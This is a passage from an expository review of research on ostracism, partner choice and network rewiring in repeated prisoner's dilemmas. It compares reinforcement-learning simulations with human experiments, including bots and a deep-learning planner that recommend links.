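Whether ostracism comes before or after cooperation seems to depend on who gains by leaving a defector. In the two-agent simulation, a defector earns 0 whether it leaves another defector or stays, so it learns nothing from leaving. Only an exploited cooperator gains by leaving, because it avoids losing a point. An agent therefore has to cooperate before it has any reason to ostracise. In the opting-out model, a defector gains 4q on average by leaving another defector, so ostracism can spread among agents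 that are still defecting.

In both models, an excluded defector earns no more than the payoff for mutual defection. But if it starts cooperating in a population of 20, it may meet another cooperator that stays with it. In the two-agent test of ostracism, the excluded agent's only possible partner had also learned to defect.

Variety among agents helps the first cooperators survive because, as in the policy-gradient model, partner choice can reward cooperation only if partners differ. With only two agents, neither can switch to a more cooperative partner. Among 20 agents that start with different random moves and keep experimenting, a few usually happen to cooperate at the same time. In the run that Leung and Turrini examined, some cooperative pairs were earning 60 points per episode by episode 100, long before most agents had learned to cooperate.

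Information probably explains less of the difference, since agents in both simulations saw their partner's last move. But in the population simulation, an agent that loses its partner plays another agent in the next round, so it can quickly show that it has changed, while a disconnected agent in the two-agent simulation cannot play until the two reconnect.

These explanations are inferred from comparing the studies, which didn't test them directly. Leung and Turrini compared learned partner choice with random matching and with an imposed leaving rule, while Ueshima and colleagues varied one agent's behaviour and the frequency of rewiring. The two simulations also differ in their payoffs, learning algorithms and episode lengths. In the tests of imposed ostracism, all 20 agents in the population followed the rule, but only one of the two agents in the pair did. Leung and Turrini got practically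 the same results with 40 and 60 agents, but running their model with two wouldn't test the explanations, because agents that separated would be paired with each other again. Adding a third agent to the simulation by Ueshima and colleagues would test the role of alternative partners more directly.

### When agents learn everything on a network

Fan and colleagues simulated 100 agents that began on a complete network, each linked to all the others, and played with the payoffs from the five-agent example. Each agent learned whether to cooperate, whether to break an existing link, and whether to accept a new one. It saw a neighbour's last move when playing or deciding whether to break a link. When deciding whether to link to a stranger, it knew only its own last move.

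An episode contained 1,500 games, or 30 per agent on average. In the main simulations, the agents also made about as many link decisions as they played games. Averaged over 200 runs, training went through four phases:

- **Up to episode 500:** agents learned to defect.
- **Episodes 500 to 7,000:** they learned Out-for-Tat and also learned to accept links with any stranger.
- **Episodes 7,000 to 10,000:** Out-for-Tat became dominant and Tit-for-Tat spread rapidly.
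- **After episode 10,000:** agents that played Tit-for-Tat or always cooperated gradually took over.

When agents could change their links, more than 80 percent were cooperating by episode 20,000, and eventually all of them were. Fewer than 20 percent cooperated when links were fixed. The agents did not copy or replace one another, so those that switched from defecting to cooperating did so through their own learning.

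Exclusion alone doesn't seem to have reformed the defectors. In the middle of training, the unconditional cooperators had the fewest links, fewer even than the defectors, because they had cut their links to the many defectors and had few other cooperators to link to. Fan and colleagues attribute the later decline of defection largely to Tit-for-Tat, because defectors earned less once more of their neighbours answered defection with defection. On this account, cutting links to defectors (Out-for-Tat) limited the cooperators' losses and gave them time to learn how to retaliate.

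Fan and colleagues also protected each agent's last link from removal, so their result doesn't show whether a completely isolated defector would reform. The visible last move is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show whom the agent was playing against. An agent that has just used Tit-for-Tat to punish a defector looks like an exploiter to its next partner, which may defect against it or leave. This problem disappears only when no defectors are left to punish.

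The population reached full cooperation when the ratio of link decisions to games was at least 0.2 or 0.1 (the paper gives both as the minimum). At ratios between 0.01 and 0.06, only about 40 percent cooperated, because agents could not cut links to defectors fast enough. But as the ratio fell further, to 0.001, cooperation unexpectedly rose again to about 95 percent.

At that rate, the agents updated only about one link per episode, so they had about 1,500 games to adjust their play between link decisions. Over 200,000 episodes, each of the 4,950 possible pairs still came up about 40 times. Agents generally learned to cut links, and the network became sparse. Fan and colleagues attribute the high cooperation to this sparseness, citing earlier findings that networks with few links per agent favour cooperation.

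*Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* also reports low cooperation at intermediate rewiring rates, in a rather different model. Each agent learns separately about each neighbour, so it can cooperate with one while defecting against another. Only a cooperator whose neighbour has defected may consider cutting the link. The modeller has therefore supplied part of the ostracism rule, and the agent learns when to use it. After a cut, mostly cooperative agents look for other cooperators, and mostly defecting agents look for other defectors.

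The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D and S = −D, so a larger D makes cooperation harder. In simulations of 50,000 agents with about four links each, cooperation exceeded 90 percent for most values of D up to 0.18 when agents could rewire their links after every round. Cooperation fell sharply when they could rewire only every 100 rounds, especially if D was above 0.15. When they could rewire only every 10,000 rounds, it partly recovered, but only if D was small. These dilemmas are mild. At D = 0.18, an agent gets only 0.18 more by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating, compared with 1 more in the two-agent test.

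The paper also tests the decision to leave a partner separately from the choice of a new one. With D = 0.18 and rewiring possible after every round, agents that cut links at random but looked for cooperators to replace them achieved almost complete cooperation. Agents that learned which links to cut but found new partners at random maintained high cooperation at most rewiring intervals, though not at intervals of around 100 rounds. Finding good partners can therefore make up for poor decisions about whom to leave, at least if agents can rewire often.

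### Defecting against strangers

Agents in the opting-out model know the last move of each new partner, which is a strong assumption in an anonymous population. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removes this assumption. Its simulation uses the same payoffs and population size as Leung and Turrini, but new partners play their first round without any information about each other. Each then sees the other's move and decides whether to stay. Agents can learn one way of behaving in the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds.

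The agents learned to defect against strangers within about 100 episodes. Most then learned to stay for a second round, even if the stranger had defected too. They came to rely on unconditional cooperation or Tit-for-Tat, together with Out-for-Tat or a rule of always staying, only in later rounds, where Out-for-Tat again became dominant before cooperation did. Cooperation settled at about 75 percent after 5 million episodes. When agents could see a new partner's last move, it had reached around 85 percent after 200,000 episodes.

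Using Out-for-Tat from the start would have broken up almost every new pair after one round, since both partners usually defected. The agents learned to ignore that first defection because another stranger would probably defect too. By staying, they at least knew something about their partner in the next round.

Some agents learned Reverse Out-for-Tat for the first round, leaving a stranger that had cooperated and staying with one that had defected. This lets a defector exploit a trusting stranger, leave before the stranger can retaliate, and start again with a clean record, much as it could by changing its name.

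Initial defection works like the hazing that Fleischmann and colleagues analysed, although nobody told the agents to use it. With these payoffs, one round of hazing is not quite enough to deter a serial cheater. The cheater alternates between earning 1 and 5, an average of 3 per round. An agent that stays and cooperates also earns 3 in every round after the first, but the cheater earns more of its points early, so it does better if the agents discount future payoffs at all.

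This calculation assumes that the cheater always finds a new partner willing to cooperate in the second round. In the simulated population, it has to choose from the available agents, many of which are defectors. If only half of them cooperate in the second round, the cheater averages 2 per round instead of 3. Russell and colleagues similarly argue that leaving in a population has greater consequences than restarting the same game. By the end of the run they examined in detail, the cooperators had paired up and the defectors could exploit only each other.

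Hazing also limits how much the population can cooperate. At the end of training, about a quarter of the agents were still changing partners each round. If nearly all of them defected when they met a new partner, those defections alone could account for most of the 25 percent shortfall from full cooperation. The overall cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence of how cooperative established partners were.

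Russell and colleagues then let agents learn separate behaviour for the first round, the second round and all later rounds. In theory, this allows a stronger deterrent, because a second round of hazing lowers a serial cheater's average payoff from 3 to about 2.3 per round. The agents learned to defect in both of the first two rounds, but mutual cooperation reached only about 60 percent after 10 million episodes. Russell and colleagues suggest that frequent switching and the greater variety of strategies made it harder for agents to discover which behaviour led to lasting rewards. Even agents that went on to cooperate also had to get through two rounds of defection, instead of one, each time they changed partners.

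## Experiments with people who can change partners

The agents in these simulations needed hundreds or thousands of episodes to learn whom to leave. People already have experience choosing whom to deal with, so researchers can see how they respond within a dozen rounds. Researchers can also randomly choose which groups may change their links. If those groups then cooperate more, being able to change links is the likely reason.

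### Slow and fast changes

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans*, recruited 785 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran 40 sessions with about 20 players each. At the start, a random fifth of all possible links existed, so a player had about four neighbours. In each round, players could pay 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or pay nothing. The payoffs on a single link were therefore T = 100, R = 50, P = 0 and S = −50. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike. They saw what each neighbour had done in the previous round, but not what the neighbour had earned. After every round, there was an 80 percent chance of another.

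In one condition, the links stayed fixed between rounds, and in another the software reshuffled them at random. In the other two, the software picked some of all possible pairs after each round, 10 percent in the slow condition and 30 percent in the fast one. One randomly chosen member of each selected pair learned the other's last move and could then cut their link, or create one if they had none, without the other person's consent.

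Rand and colleagues found that cooperation declined in the fixed, reshuffled and slow conditions but stayed high in the fast one. Players tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

Even the fast condition gave victims little chance to leave. In each round, a particular link had a 30 percent chance of coming up for a possible change, and the victim made the decision in only half of those cases. An exploited player therefore had a 15 percent chance per round of being able to drop a particular defector. The average wait was between six and seven rounds, longer than the five rounds a session was expected to last.

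Missing out on new partners may have mattered more to defectors than losing old ones. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* and found that in the early rounds of the fast condition, participants formed many more links than they cut. By the fifth round, they did both about equally often.

In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011), people in groups of 10 played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end, choosing a separate move for each partner. Two cooperators earned 25 cents each and two defectors earned nothing, while a defector paired with a cooperator earned 40 cents and the cooperator lost 10. In some groups, players could also end a relationship and receive a random new partner. These groups cooperated more than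 those with fixed links, and their members broke links mainly with defectors. Players in the fixed groups could already retaliate against one partner without harming the others, so the difference suggests that the option to leave increases cooperation beyond what retaliation alone achieves.

### Why people often keep a defector

*Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) gave players much more control over their links. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds with T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = −1, and everyone started with five partners. Players could see up to five past moves by every member of the group. They chose whom to drop and whom to approach, and a new link needed the other player's consent. Depending on the session, they could rewire after every round, every third round or every sixth, and make one, three or five changes each time. The limit therefore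 ranged from 1 to 55 changes per player over a whole game.

Wang and colleagues found that when players could change partners at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80 and 100 percent until near the end, while it declined on fixed networks. A single change every three rounds increased cooperation significantly, and more frequent changes increased it further, but by less and less. They found no threshold like the critical updating rate in the model by Santos and colleagues.

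Players rarely cut links, however. Deletions made up only 10 percent of all changes, and cooperators accepted about 40 percent of the links that defectors proposed to them. The payoffs help explain why. The table shows how much one change to their links would add to a player's score per round if everyone kept making the same moves.

| Change | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator adds a cooperator | +4 | +4 |
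| A cooperator cuts a defector | +1 | +5 |
| A defector cuts another defector | −1 | +1 |

With the original payoffs, a cooperator gained more by using a change to find another cooperator than by dropping a defector. But once nearly everyone had a link to everyone else, which took only about four rounds in the sessions with the most changes, cooperators had nobody left to add. The advantage of finding new partners therefore doesn't explain why, when a few defectors appeared, cooperators started defecting too instead of cutting those links. In the short run, retaliating against a defector raised a cooperator's payoff from −1 to 1, while cutting the link raised it only to 0.

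Wang and colleagues then ran 12 more sessions with S = −5 and P = −1. A cooperator linked to a defector could now raise its payoff from −5 to 0 by cutting the link, but only to −1 by defecting in return. Deletions rose to 22 percent of all changes. In seven of nine sessions, cooperation exceeded 90 percent in nine of the 12 rounds, and it lasted longer than before. They attribute the improvement to people's greater willingness to cut links. That is plausible, but they changed S and P together, and the harsher payoffs may have changed how people played in other ways.

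### Signs of deterrence

With the original payoffs, players who could rewire at least every third round cooperated more from the first round. Nobody had yet lost a link or escaped a defector, so protection, sorting and reform can't explain this difference. The players must have expected cooperation to help them keep their partners or attract new ones. When players could rewire only once, halfway through the game, there was little difference at the start.

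Many of them had good reason to expect this, since they had probably seen defectors struggle to find partners in earlier games. Only 108 people took part in the 94 sessions, so each played about 21 games on average.

Cooperation also collapsed towards the end of the game, when future partners no longer mattered much. With the original payoffs, it ended as low as on fixed networks. The collapse suggests that many players had been cooperating for strategic reasons, since players whose disposition had become more cooperative would have kept cooperating. It doesn't show how many were strategic, because some players who defected late were only responding to others who had defected first.

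### When links change too fast

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, tested nine updating rates, from 0 to 100 percent of pairs per round. They used the same payoffs and procedure for changing links as Rand and colleagues. The 1,529 participants played in 90 sessions, ten at each rate, with an average of 17 players per session. Everyone took part only once, and nobody knew the updating rate or that the game would last 15 rounds.

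About 65 percent of players cooperated in the first round, whatever the rate. This fits the idea that the early difference in the experiment by Wang and colleagues came from knowing the rules and having played before. (It is weak support, because Shirado and colleagues kept only sessions in which between 40 and 85 percent cooperated at the start.)

Cooperation held up best when 70 percent of pairs had a chance to change their link in each round, and it declined at 0, 30 and 100 percent. When these chances were scarce, players accepted almost any partner, including defectors. They became choosier as they gained links. At the highest rates, players gained links so quickly that cooperators soon had many defectors to drop, and the defectors kept linking to them again. Cooperators cut these links faster than defectors formed them only at rates between 70 and 90 percent.

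This account is incomplete because a higher updating rate gives defectors more chances to return but also gives cooperators more chances to leave. In the link equations of Pacheco and colleagues, speeding up both processes equally doesn't change how often a cooperator and a defector are linked. The decline at 100 percent must therefore depend on how people reacted, perhaps to the many defectors they had accepted in the first few rounds. Some people responded by defecting, which gave their neighbours a reason to defect too.

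Defectors who had been cut off could also create new links, since doing so didn't require the other player's consent. Shirado and colleagues acknowledge that requiring mutual consent would probably have changed the result. Where Wang and colleagues required consent, they saw no harm from fast updating. In their modified game, players who could change all 23 of their possible links after every round cooperated about as much as those who could change five. Fast updating therefore seems harmful mainly where exploiters can link to others without their consent.

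The two experiments with the same linking procedure also produced different results at a rate of 30 percent. Rand and colleagues saw stable cooperation, while Shirado and colleagues saw a decline. This may be because Shirado and colleagues' game ran for fifteen rounds, which left more time for cooperation to decay than the expected five rounds in the other experiment. The difference makes it hard to recommend any particular rate, and Shirado and colleagues put more weight on the shape of the curve than on the exact position of its peak.

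### How protecting cooperators keeps them cooperating

Shirado and colleagues also estimated how likely players were to change their behaviour, depending on what their neighbours had done. The table gives the probabilities implied by their equations.

| Neighbours who cooperated | A cooperator starts defecting | A defector starts cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 10% |
| Half | 40% | 29% |
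| All | 5% | 59% |

Suppose that 65 percent of the population cooperate, and that the same share of each person's neighbours do. In the next round, about 16 percent of the population will switch to defection and 13 percent to cooperation, so cooperation declines. If cooperators raise the share of cooperators among their own neighbours to 75 percent, while the share among defectors' neighbours stays at 65 percent, only about 11 percent of the population will switch to defection and 13 percent will still switch to cooperation, so cooperation grows.

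Rewiring can therefore sustain cooperation without making defectors cooperate, by keeping cooperators from meeting so many defectors that they give up. Jordan and colleagues found the same weakness in the data from Rand's experiment, where players with more defecting neighbours were more likely to start defecting, even when links changed quickly. Many retaliated at once, though they could have kept cooperating until they had a chance to leave.

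The table also suggests that leaving defectors with only each other as neighbours can delay their switch to cooperation. A defector whose neighbours all cooperate is nearly six times as likely to switch as one whose neighbours all defect. However, players in most sessions partly chose their neighbours, so those with cooperative neighbours may have differed from the others to begin with.

### What people need to know about each other

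In most of these experiments, people who could change their links also learned how potential partners had behaved, so either the freedom to change links or the information could have raised cooperation. Shared information may have little effect on cooperation when people can't leave their partners. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016), 156 people played repeated two-person prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some saw only the outcomes of their own games, while others saw the outcomes of every game in their group. The extra information didn't increase cooperation.

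*The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, by Gallo and Yan (2015), compares the effects of knowing everyone's past behaviour and knowing who is linked to whom when players can choose their partners. Gallo and Yan found that knowing everyone's past behaviour was crucial for a high level of cooperation, while knowing the network had no effect on the overall level. When players had both kinds of information, though, cooperators formed their own community and earned more than the members of the less cooperative one.

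*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, 2018) reached a different conclusion about reputation from Gallo and Yan. Of its 2,675 participants, some had no information about potential partners, some knew the records of their neighbours' neighbours, and some knew everyone's record. Reputations influenced whom people chose, but the level of cooperation depended on whether links could change. The experiments had different rules for finding partners, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Know Thy Neighbor*, described earlier, supports Gallo and Yan's conclusion, since cooperation there fell sharply when checking a stranger became expensive.

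A player who knows nothing about strangers can still leave a partner who has defected. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (2017) tested whether this is enough to increase cooperation by withholding the reputations of all potential partners. Being able to change partners increased cooperation and earnings, but only among prosocial people, who care about other people's payoffs as well as their own. Their relationships lasted longer because they cooperated more often. The option to leave can therefore protect people already inclined to cooperate, even without reputations, but it apparently did little to make others cooperate.

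Melamed and colleagues also found that fixed networks produced as much cooperation as changeable ones when players could choose a separate move for each neighbour. The students in the Beijing experiment even cooperated more when they couldn't leave. The evidence is mixed, because Fehl and colleagues found an advantage for changeable links even with separate moves. But much of the benefit of changing partners in the experiments by Rand, Shirado and their colleagues may come from letting players respond to one defector without hurting everyone else.

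Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018) found in *The strength of dynamic ties* that when people could alter some of their links, they cooperated more even in links that nobody could cut. This matters outside the laboratory, where people can change their friends more easily than their relatives or colleagues.

### Whether excluded people change

Rand told the Harvard Gazette, in *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), that people who had initially defected were twice as likely to become cooperative after others had shunned them. This is the most direct sign of reform in his experiment, but other players chose whom to shun, so the defectors they dropped may have differed from those they kept, for example in how many cooperative neighbours they had. A change from one round to the next also doesn't show that someone will keep cooperating.

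The later analysis by Jordan and colleagues suggests that defectors switched to cooperation partly in the hope of gaining new partners. In the second round of the fast condition, a defector's odds of switching were about 1.5 times as high when all its neighbours cooperated as when none did, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By the fifth round, when new links had become less common, this ratio was about five. Early on, defectors were fairly likely to switch even if their current neighbours gave them little reason to.

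Jordan and colleagues then found that individual players who had just gained more new neighbours paid less attention to how cooperative their neighbours had been when deciding whether to switch. The number of links a player had just lost had no such effect. This fits the idea that players were trying to attract partners better than the idea that they were reacting to punishment, although losing links may also have encouraged some defectors to change.

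Shirado and colleagues describe a group of persistent defectors, who defected regardless of what their neighbours did and seemed unaffected by losing links. When cooperators couldn't get away from them quickly enough, defection spread to people who would otherwise have cooperated.

Removing someone from a whole group is harsher than cutting one link. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let group members vote to expel one another, much as in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model. Contributions rose to nearly 100 percent of what members could give. This result combines the effects of sorting and deterrence. It provides little evidence about reform, because studying reform requires following the people who were expelled.

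*Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, by Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), reports an experiment in which 216 people played a public goods game in groups whose membership changed between rounds. Players could send a note about a former group member to that person's next group. In one condition, the recipients could also exclude someone from the coming round. Recipients used the notes to exclude selfish players, who later contributed about as much as people who had never been excluded.

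This is better evidence of reform than a rising average, because it concerns the same people before and after exclusion. But they returned to a game in which others could gossip about them and exclude them again, so they may have contributed out of caution, without becoming more willing to cooperate where nobody was watching. Part of the improvement could also be chance, since people excluded after an unusually low contribution would tend to give more next time anyway. Solda's experiments suggest that how people respond may also depend on who decided to exclude them.

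### Who gains from it

As in the five-agent example, cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector lowers the group's total earnings in these games. Such a pair earns 50 points per round in the experiments by Rand and Shirado, 30 cents in the one by Fehl, and 6 points in the original game by Wang. Cutting links can raise the group's total only if people cooperate more or replace the lost links with better ones.

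Wang and colleagues report that average payoffs, which include those of defectors, rose severalfold when players could rewire. But players also gained many more links. With five partners each, players who always cooperate earn 20 points each per round. If all 24 players are linked to each other, they earn 23 points each even if everyone always defects, and 92 if everyone cooperates. The higher payoffs are a benefit of letting people choose their partners, but most of the increase could come from the added links, so it doesn't show that players gained more than they lost by excluding defectors.

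In the expulsion experiment, total earnings were also significantly closer to the maximum than in groups that couldn't expel anyone, and contributions were again much higher. Neither result means that everyone gained, because average earnings can rise while the people left at the edge of the network lose. *Prosocial Orientation* reports greater inequality on changeable networks, because prosocial people kept their partners and the income that came with them.

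### What carries over to other agents

Wang and colleagues observed very different behaviour from what game theory predicts. People who played the game with modified payoffs cooperated almost completely until near the end. In theory, selfish players who know that a game will last 12 rounds, and who expect everyone else to be selfish, should defect throughout. With the original payoffs, they should also link to as many others as possible, because even mutual defection earns a point. With the modified payoffs, they should cut every link they can, which would leave the whole group isolated.

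People's existing attitudes probably account for much of this gap. Many people start by cooperating, resent being exploited and dislike being left out, so losing a link means more to them than losing points. An agent that cares only about its payoff might not cooperate at all, and one that doesn't resent exploitation might not engage in the retaliation that spread defection in several of these experiments. The effect of payoffs is the safest result to apply to artificial agents, because any agent that gains more from a new link than from cutting a bad one has a reason to tolerate defectors, whether or not it is human.

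The games were also short, lasting about five to 30 rounds. A player who lost a partner gave up only a few rounds of income and had little time to rebuild a reputation. Exclusion might deter people more in a longer relationship, but persistent defectors would also have more time to find new victims.

These experiments randomise whether people can change partners, so they are good evidence that this opportunity can raise cooperation. They don't randomise who loses a link. To test whether losing links reforms defectors, researchers could have software cut the links of randomly chosen defectors, leave similar defectors connected, and later give both groups new partners who know nothing about their past. If the excluded defectors then cooperated more than the others, even in a final round when cooperating could no longer win them partners, exclusion would have changed more than their calculation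 of what they gain by cooperating.

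## Experiments in which software decides who is linked to whom

In experiments where people rewire their own networks, they mostly shun defectors, so the results can't show whether another use of the same links would work better. If software suggests the changes instead, researchers can give groups different policies, such as separating defectors from cooperators or placing them among cooperators, and compare the outcomes.

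### Bots that suggest whom to leave

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) added simple programs, or bots, to groups of 16 people who played for money. In each of 30 rounds, players either paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or paid nothing. The payoffs per link, in cents, were therefore T = 10, R = 5, P = 0 and S = −5. Each person started with one bot and an average of 4.4 people as neighbours. After every round, 5 percent of all pairs of people could change their link, and one member of each pair decided alone.

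In three of the conditions, the bots always cooperated and offered the people they were linked to extra chances to change a link, which raised the rate of such chances from 5 to 16 percent. People could decline these offers. "Disengaged" bots offered to cut a link to a defector. "Engaged" bots offered a new link to a cooperator, whether or not the recipient had cooperated. "Random" bots made offers without regard to how people had behaved. Eight groups played in each condition.

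| Condition | Cooperating in the first round | Cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random bots | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Engaged bots | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Disengaged bots | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that only played the game did not stop the decline, whether they always cooperated or used Tit-for-Tat. The groups with disengaged bots happened to start low, which may account for part of their rise, but they also finished 11 points above the groups with random bots. Since the same 16 people played throughout, an increase of 19 points means about three more people per group were cooperating at the end, which sorting alone can't produce. The effect persisted when players knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

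Engaged bots probably failed because they introduced defectors to cooperators but never helped the cooperators cut links with defectors. Shirado and Christakis found, as earlier experiments had, that each extra defecting neighbour makes people less likely to cooperate.

However, new links helped when they were well timed. In a further experiment, a single bot with five links raised cooperation in groups of 16. It cut its links to defectors and formed links with cooperators, then suggested that those cooperators drop any defecting neighbours. Once a cooperator had no defecting neighbours left, the bot offered it a link to another cooperator. These offers made up more than half of the bot's interventions in later rounds.

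### A planner trained on simulated people

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) used the same payoffs and group size but replaced the bots with a planner, a program outside the game that recommended which links to make or break. In each of 15 rounds, the planner received data on the whole network and everyone's latest move. Players could accept or reject its recommendations.

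The planner learned by trial and error, which would have taken far too many games with real people, so McKee and colleagues built simulated players to train it. After the first round, a simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on its own disposition, how many neighbours it had, and the number and share of those neighbours who had cooperated. Its chance of accepting a recommendation depended on whether the recommendation was to make or break a link and whether the other player had just cooperated. The researchers fitted these probabilities to the behaviour of people in the comparison groups.

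The planner was a graph neural network, which combines information about each player with information about the players linked to them. It began with random recommendations and gradually favoured those that led to more reward. The reward combined the players' earnings with the quality of the planner's recommendations. McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies from different random starting points, for up to 50 million rounds each. The copies learned similar policies, and the researchers tested one of them with people.

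They compared it with three alternatives. One left the network fixed, and another recommended changing a random 30 percent of all possible links each round. The third, called cooperative clustering, adapted the separation strategy of Shirado and Christakis. It recommended cutting links between cooperators and defectors, then linking cooperators to one another, along with a few random changes.

Across the four conditions, 69.5 percent of players cooperated at the start. By the last round, cooperation had fallen to 42.8 percent in the fixed networks, 57.0 percent with random recommendations and 61.2 percent with cooperative clustering. Under the planner it rose to 77.7 percent.

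### Where the planner put defectors

The table shows how often the planner recommended a change when it had the chance.

| Players' latest moves | Make a missing link | Break an existing link |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

The planner followed nearly fixed rules for links between two cooperators and links between two defectors, but its treatment of mixed links, those between a cooperator and a defector, changed during the game. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to link to a cooperator in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four, and the planner increasingly recommended cutting mixed links.

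This produced a core of almost entirely cooperators, with most defectors at the edge. By the last round, cooperators had about six more links than defectors on average, but the defectors' few neighbours were nearly all cooperators. Defectors were far from isolated. The paper's counts imply that, over the whole game, about two-thirds of possible links between a cooperator and a defector were in place when the planner made its recommendations, compared with 87 percent between cooperators and 39 percent between defectors.

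The same counts imply that the planner recommended about 35 changes per round, almost the same as the 36 in the random condition, so its advantage over random recommendations came from choosing better links to change.

### Why this might turn defectors into cooperators

An example with 12 cooperators and four defectors shows how placement could work. Under separation, agents link only to others of their own type. Under placement, the cooperators all link to one another, and each defector links to six cooperators and no defectors, so each cooperator has two defecting neighbours. The last two columns are based on the probabilities that Shirado and colleagues estimated in their earlier experiment on updating rates.

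| Arrangement | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group total | Expected to stop cooperating | Expected to start cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 55¢ | 0¢ | $6.60 | 0.6 people | 0.4 people |
| Placement | 45¢ | 60¢ | $7.80 | 1.3 people | 2.4 people |
| Everyone linked | 35¢ | 120¢ | $9.00 | 2.1 people | 1.9 people |

Separating cooperators from defectors keeps the cooperators cooperating but leaves defectors with only other defectors to follow. Linking everyone leads many defectors to switch, but even more cooperators stop cooperating. Linking defectors only to cooperators gains about one cooperator per round, because each defector sees only cooperation, while defectors make up just two of a cooperator's 13 neighbours. Linking everyone brings in the most money this round, but the group would earn $12 if everyone cooperated, so it can make sense to give up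 some earnings now to get there.

Cooperative clustering does not cut links between defectors, but cutting them can make defectors more likely to switch to cooperation. Neither player loses by it, because a link between two defectors earns them nothing. If a defector has three cooperating and three defecting neighbours, cutting its links to the three defectors raises its chance of switching from 29 to 59 percent without exposing another cooperator to it.

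The probabilities come from a different experiment and may overstate how much cooperative neighbours influence a defector. But the example does match the surprising finding that defectors' average earnings under the planner never fell below those of cooperators. In the example, a defector's earnings fall from 60 to 30 cents when it starts cooperating, and it needs links to all 12 cooperators to get back to 60. McKee and colleagues conclude that short-term earnings can't fully explain why people cooperated, and suggest that a sense of fairness and a tendency to conform probably played a part.

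With disengaged bots, by contrast, cooperators gradually began to earn more than defectors. Cooperation ended close to 80 percent in both experiments, so people don't seem to need a financial penalty to stop defecting.

### How far the comparison goes

To test whether the neural network's success depended on something harder to interpret, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple "encouragement" rule that imitated its policy using only the two players' latest moves and the round number. The rule recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8 percent of the time in the first round and 72.2 percent in the last. In 14 new groups, it raised cooperation about as much as the network had.

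The planner had also created unusually dense networks, so the researchers tested whether many links alone were enough to sustain cooperation. One new planner matched the first planner's number of links but ignored how people behaved, and another tried to link everyone. Cooperation declined under both, and much faster under the second.

These tests support the policy as a whole but don't show which part of it matters. No condition combined cooperative clustering with removing links between defectors, so removing those links might account for some of the improvement credited to a conciliatory approach. The study also didn't repeat the exact procedure of the disengaged bots, which had raised cooperation, whereas cooperative clustering only slowed its decline. Placement worked better than one version of separation, but a better version of separation might work as well as placement.

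In both experiments, more people switched to cooperation than away from it while the software was running. This is evidence of reform only in a limited sense, because neither experiment observed the same people in a later game without the software.

The evidence on total welfare is also favourable but incomplete. Groups under the planner earned a lot compared with the other groups and shared the earnings fairly equally. But some of the gain could come from having more links, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Disengaged bots reduced the number of links at first, but by the end it had returned to the level in groups without bots.

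### Why agents might not do this themselves

The planner could observe the whole network, but the success of the encouragement rule suggests that agents wouldn't need to. Two agents that know each other's latest moves and the round number could apply the same rule to their own link. The greater difficulty is that placement requires cooperators to accept a loss.

Each mixed link costs the cooperator 5 cents per round and brings the defector 10, so cutting it lowers the group's total, as in the five-agent example. If one cooperator in the placement example cuts its links to both of its defectors, it saves 10 cents per round. Each defector still has five neighbours, all cooperating, so by the same estimates its chance of switching stays at 59 percent, and the cooperator can link to it again once it has switched. As with costly punishment, each cooperator would rather leave the work of reforming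 defectors to the others, and if they all do so, cooperators and defectors end up separated.

People may be more willing to accept this loss than agents that care only about their payoffs. In Wang and colleagues' study, cooperators accepted many of the links that defectors proposed, even without a planner's recommendation. In McKee's study, many links between cooperators and defectors survived even though people could refuse.

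An agent that understood the planner's policy could also exploit it by defecting for as long as the planner kept sending it cooperators. The simulated players used in training responded to their neighbours but never learned to manipulate the planner. Real players had only 15 rounds to find out how it worked. Since defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average, the policy would probably do little to deter an agent that already knew how to exploit it.

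### Planners and bots among simulated agents

Nobody appears to have directly repeated McKee's experiment with artificial agents as the players. In the closest follow-up, *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems*, Chen and Heydari (2024) trained a manager with limited authority to add and delete links among simulated agents. The manager first chooses an agent, then a link to add to or remove from that agent, so that the number of options stays manageable as the network grows. The agents imitate others that earn more.

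When agents rarely imitated one another, the manager preserved cooperation by building a core of cooperators, much as McKee's planner did. When they imitated more often, defection spread and the network became sparse and chain-like. This is a reason for caution about placing defectors among cooperators to reform them. If the defectors earn more there, as they did in McKee's groups, cooperators that copy successful neighbours will learn to defect. Chen and Heydari also found that the manager's level of authority affected whether the agents rebelled or the system collapsed.

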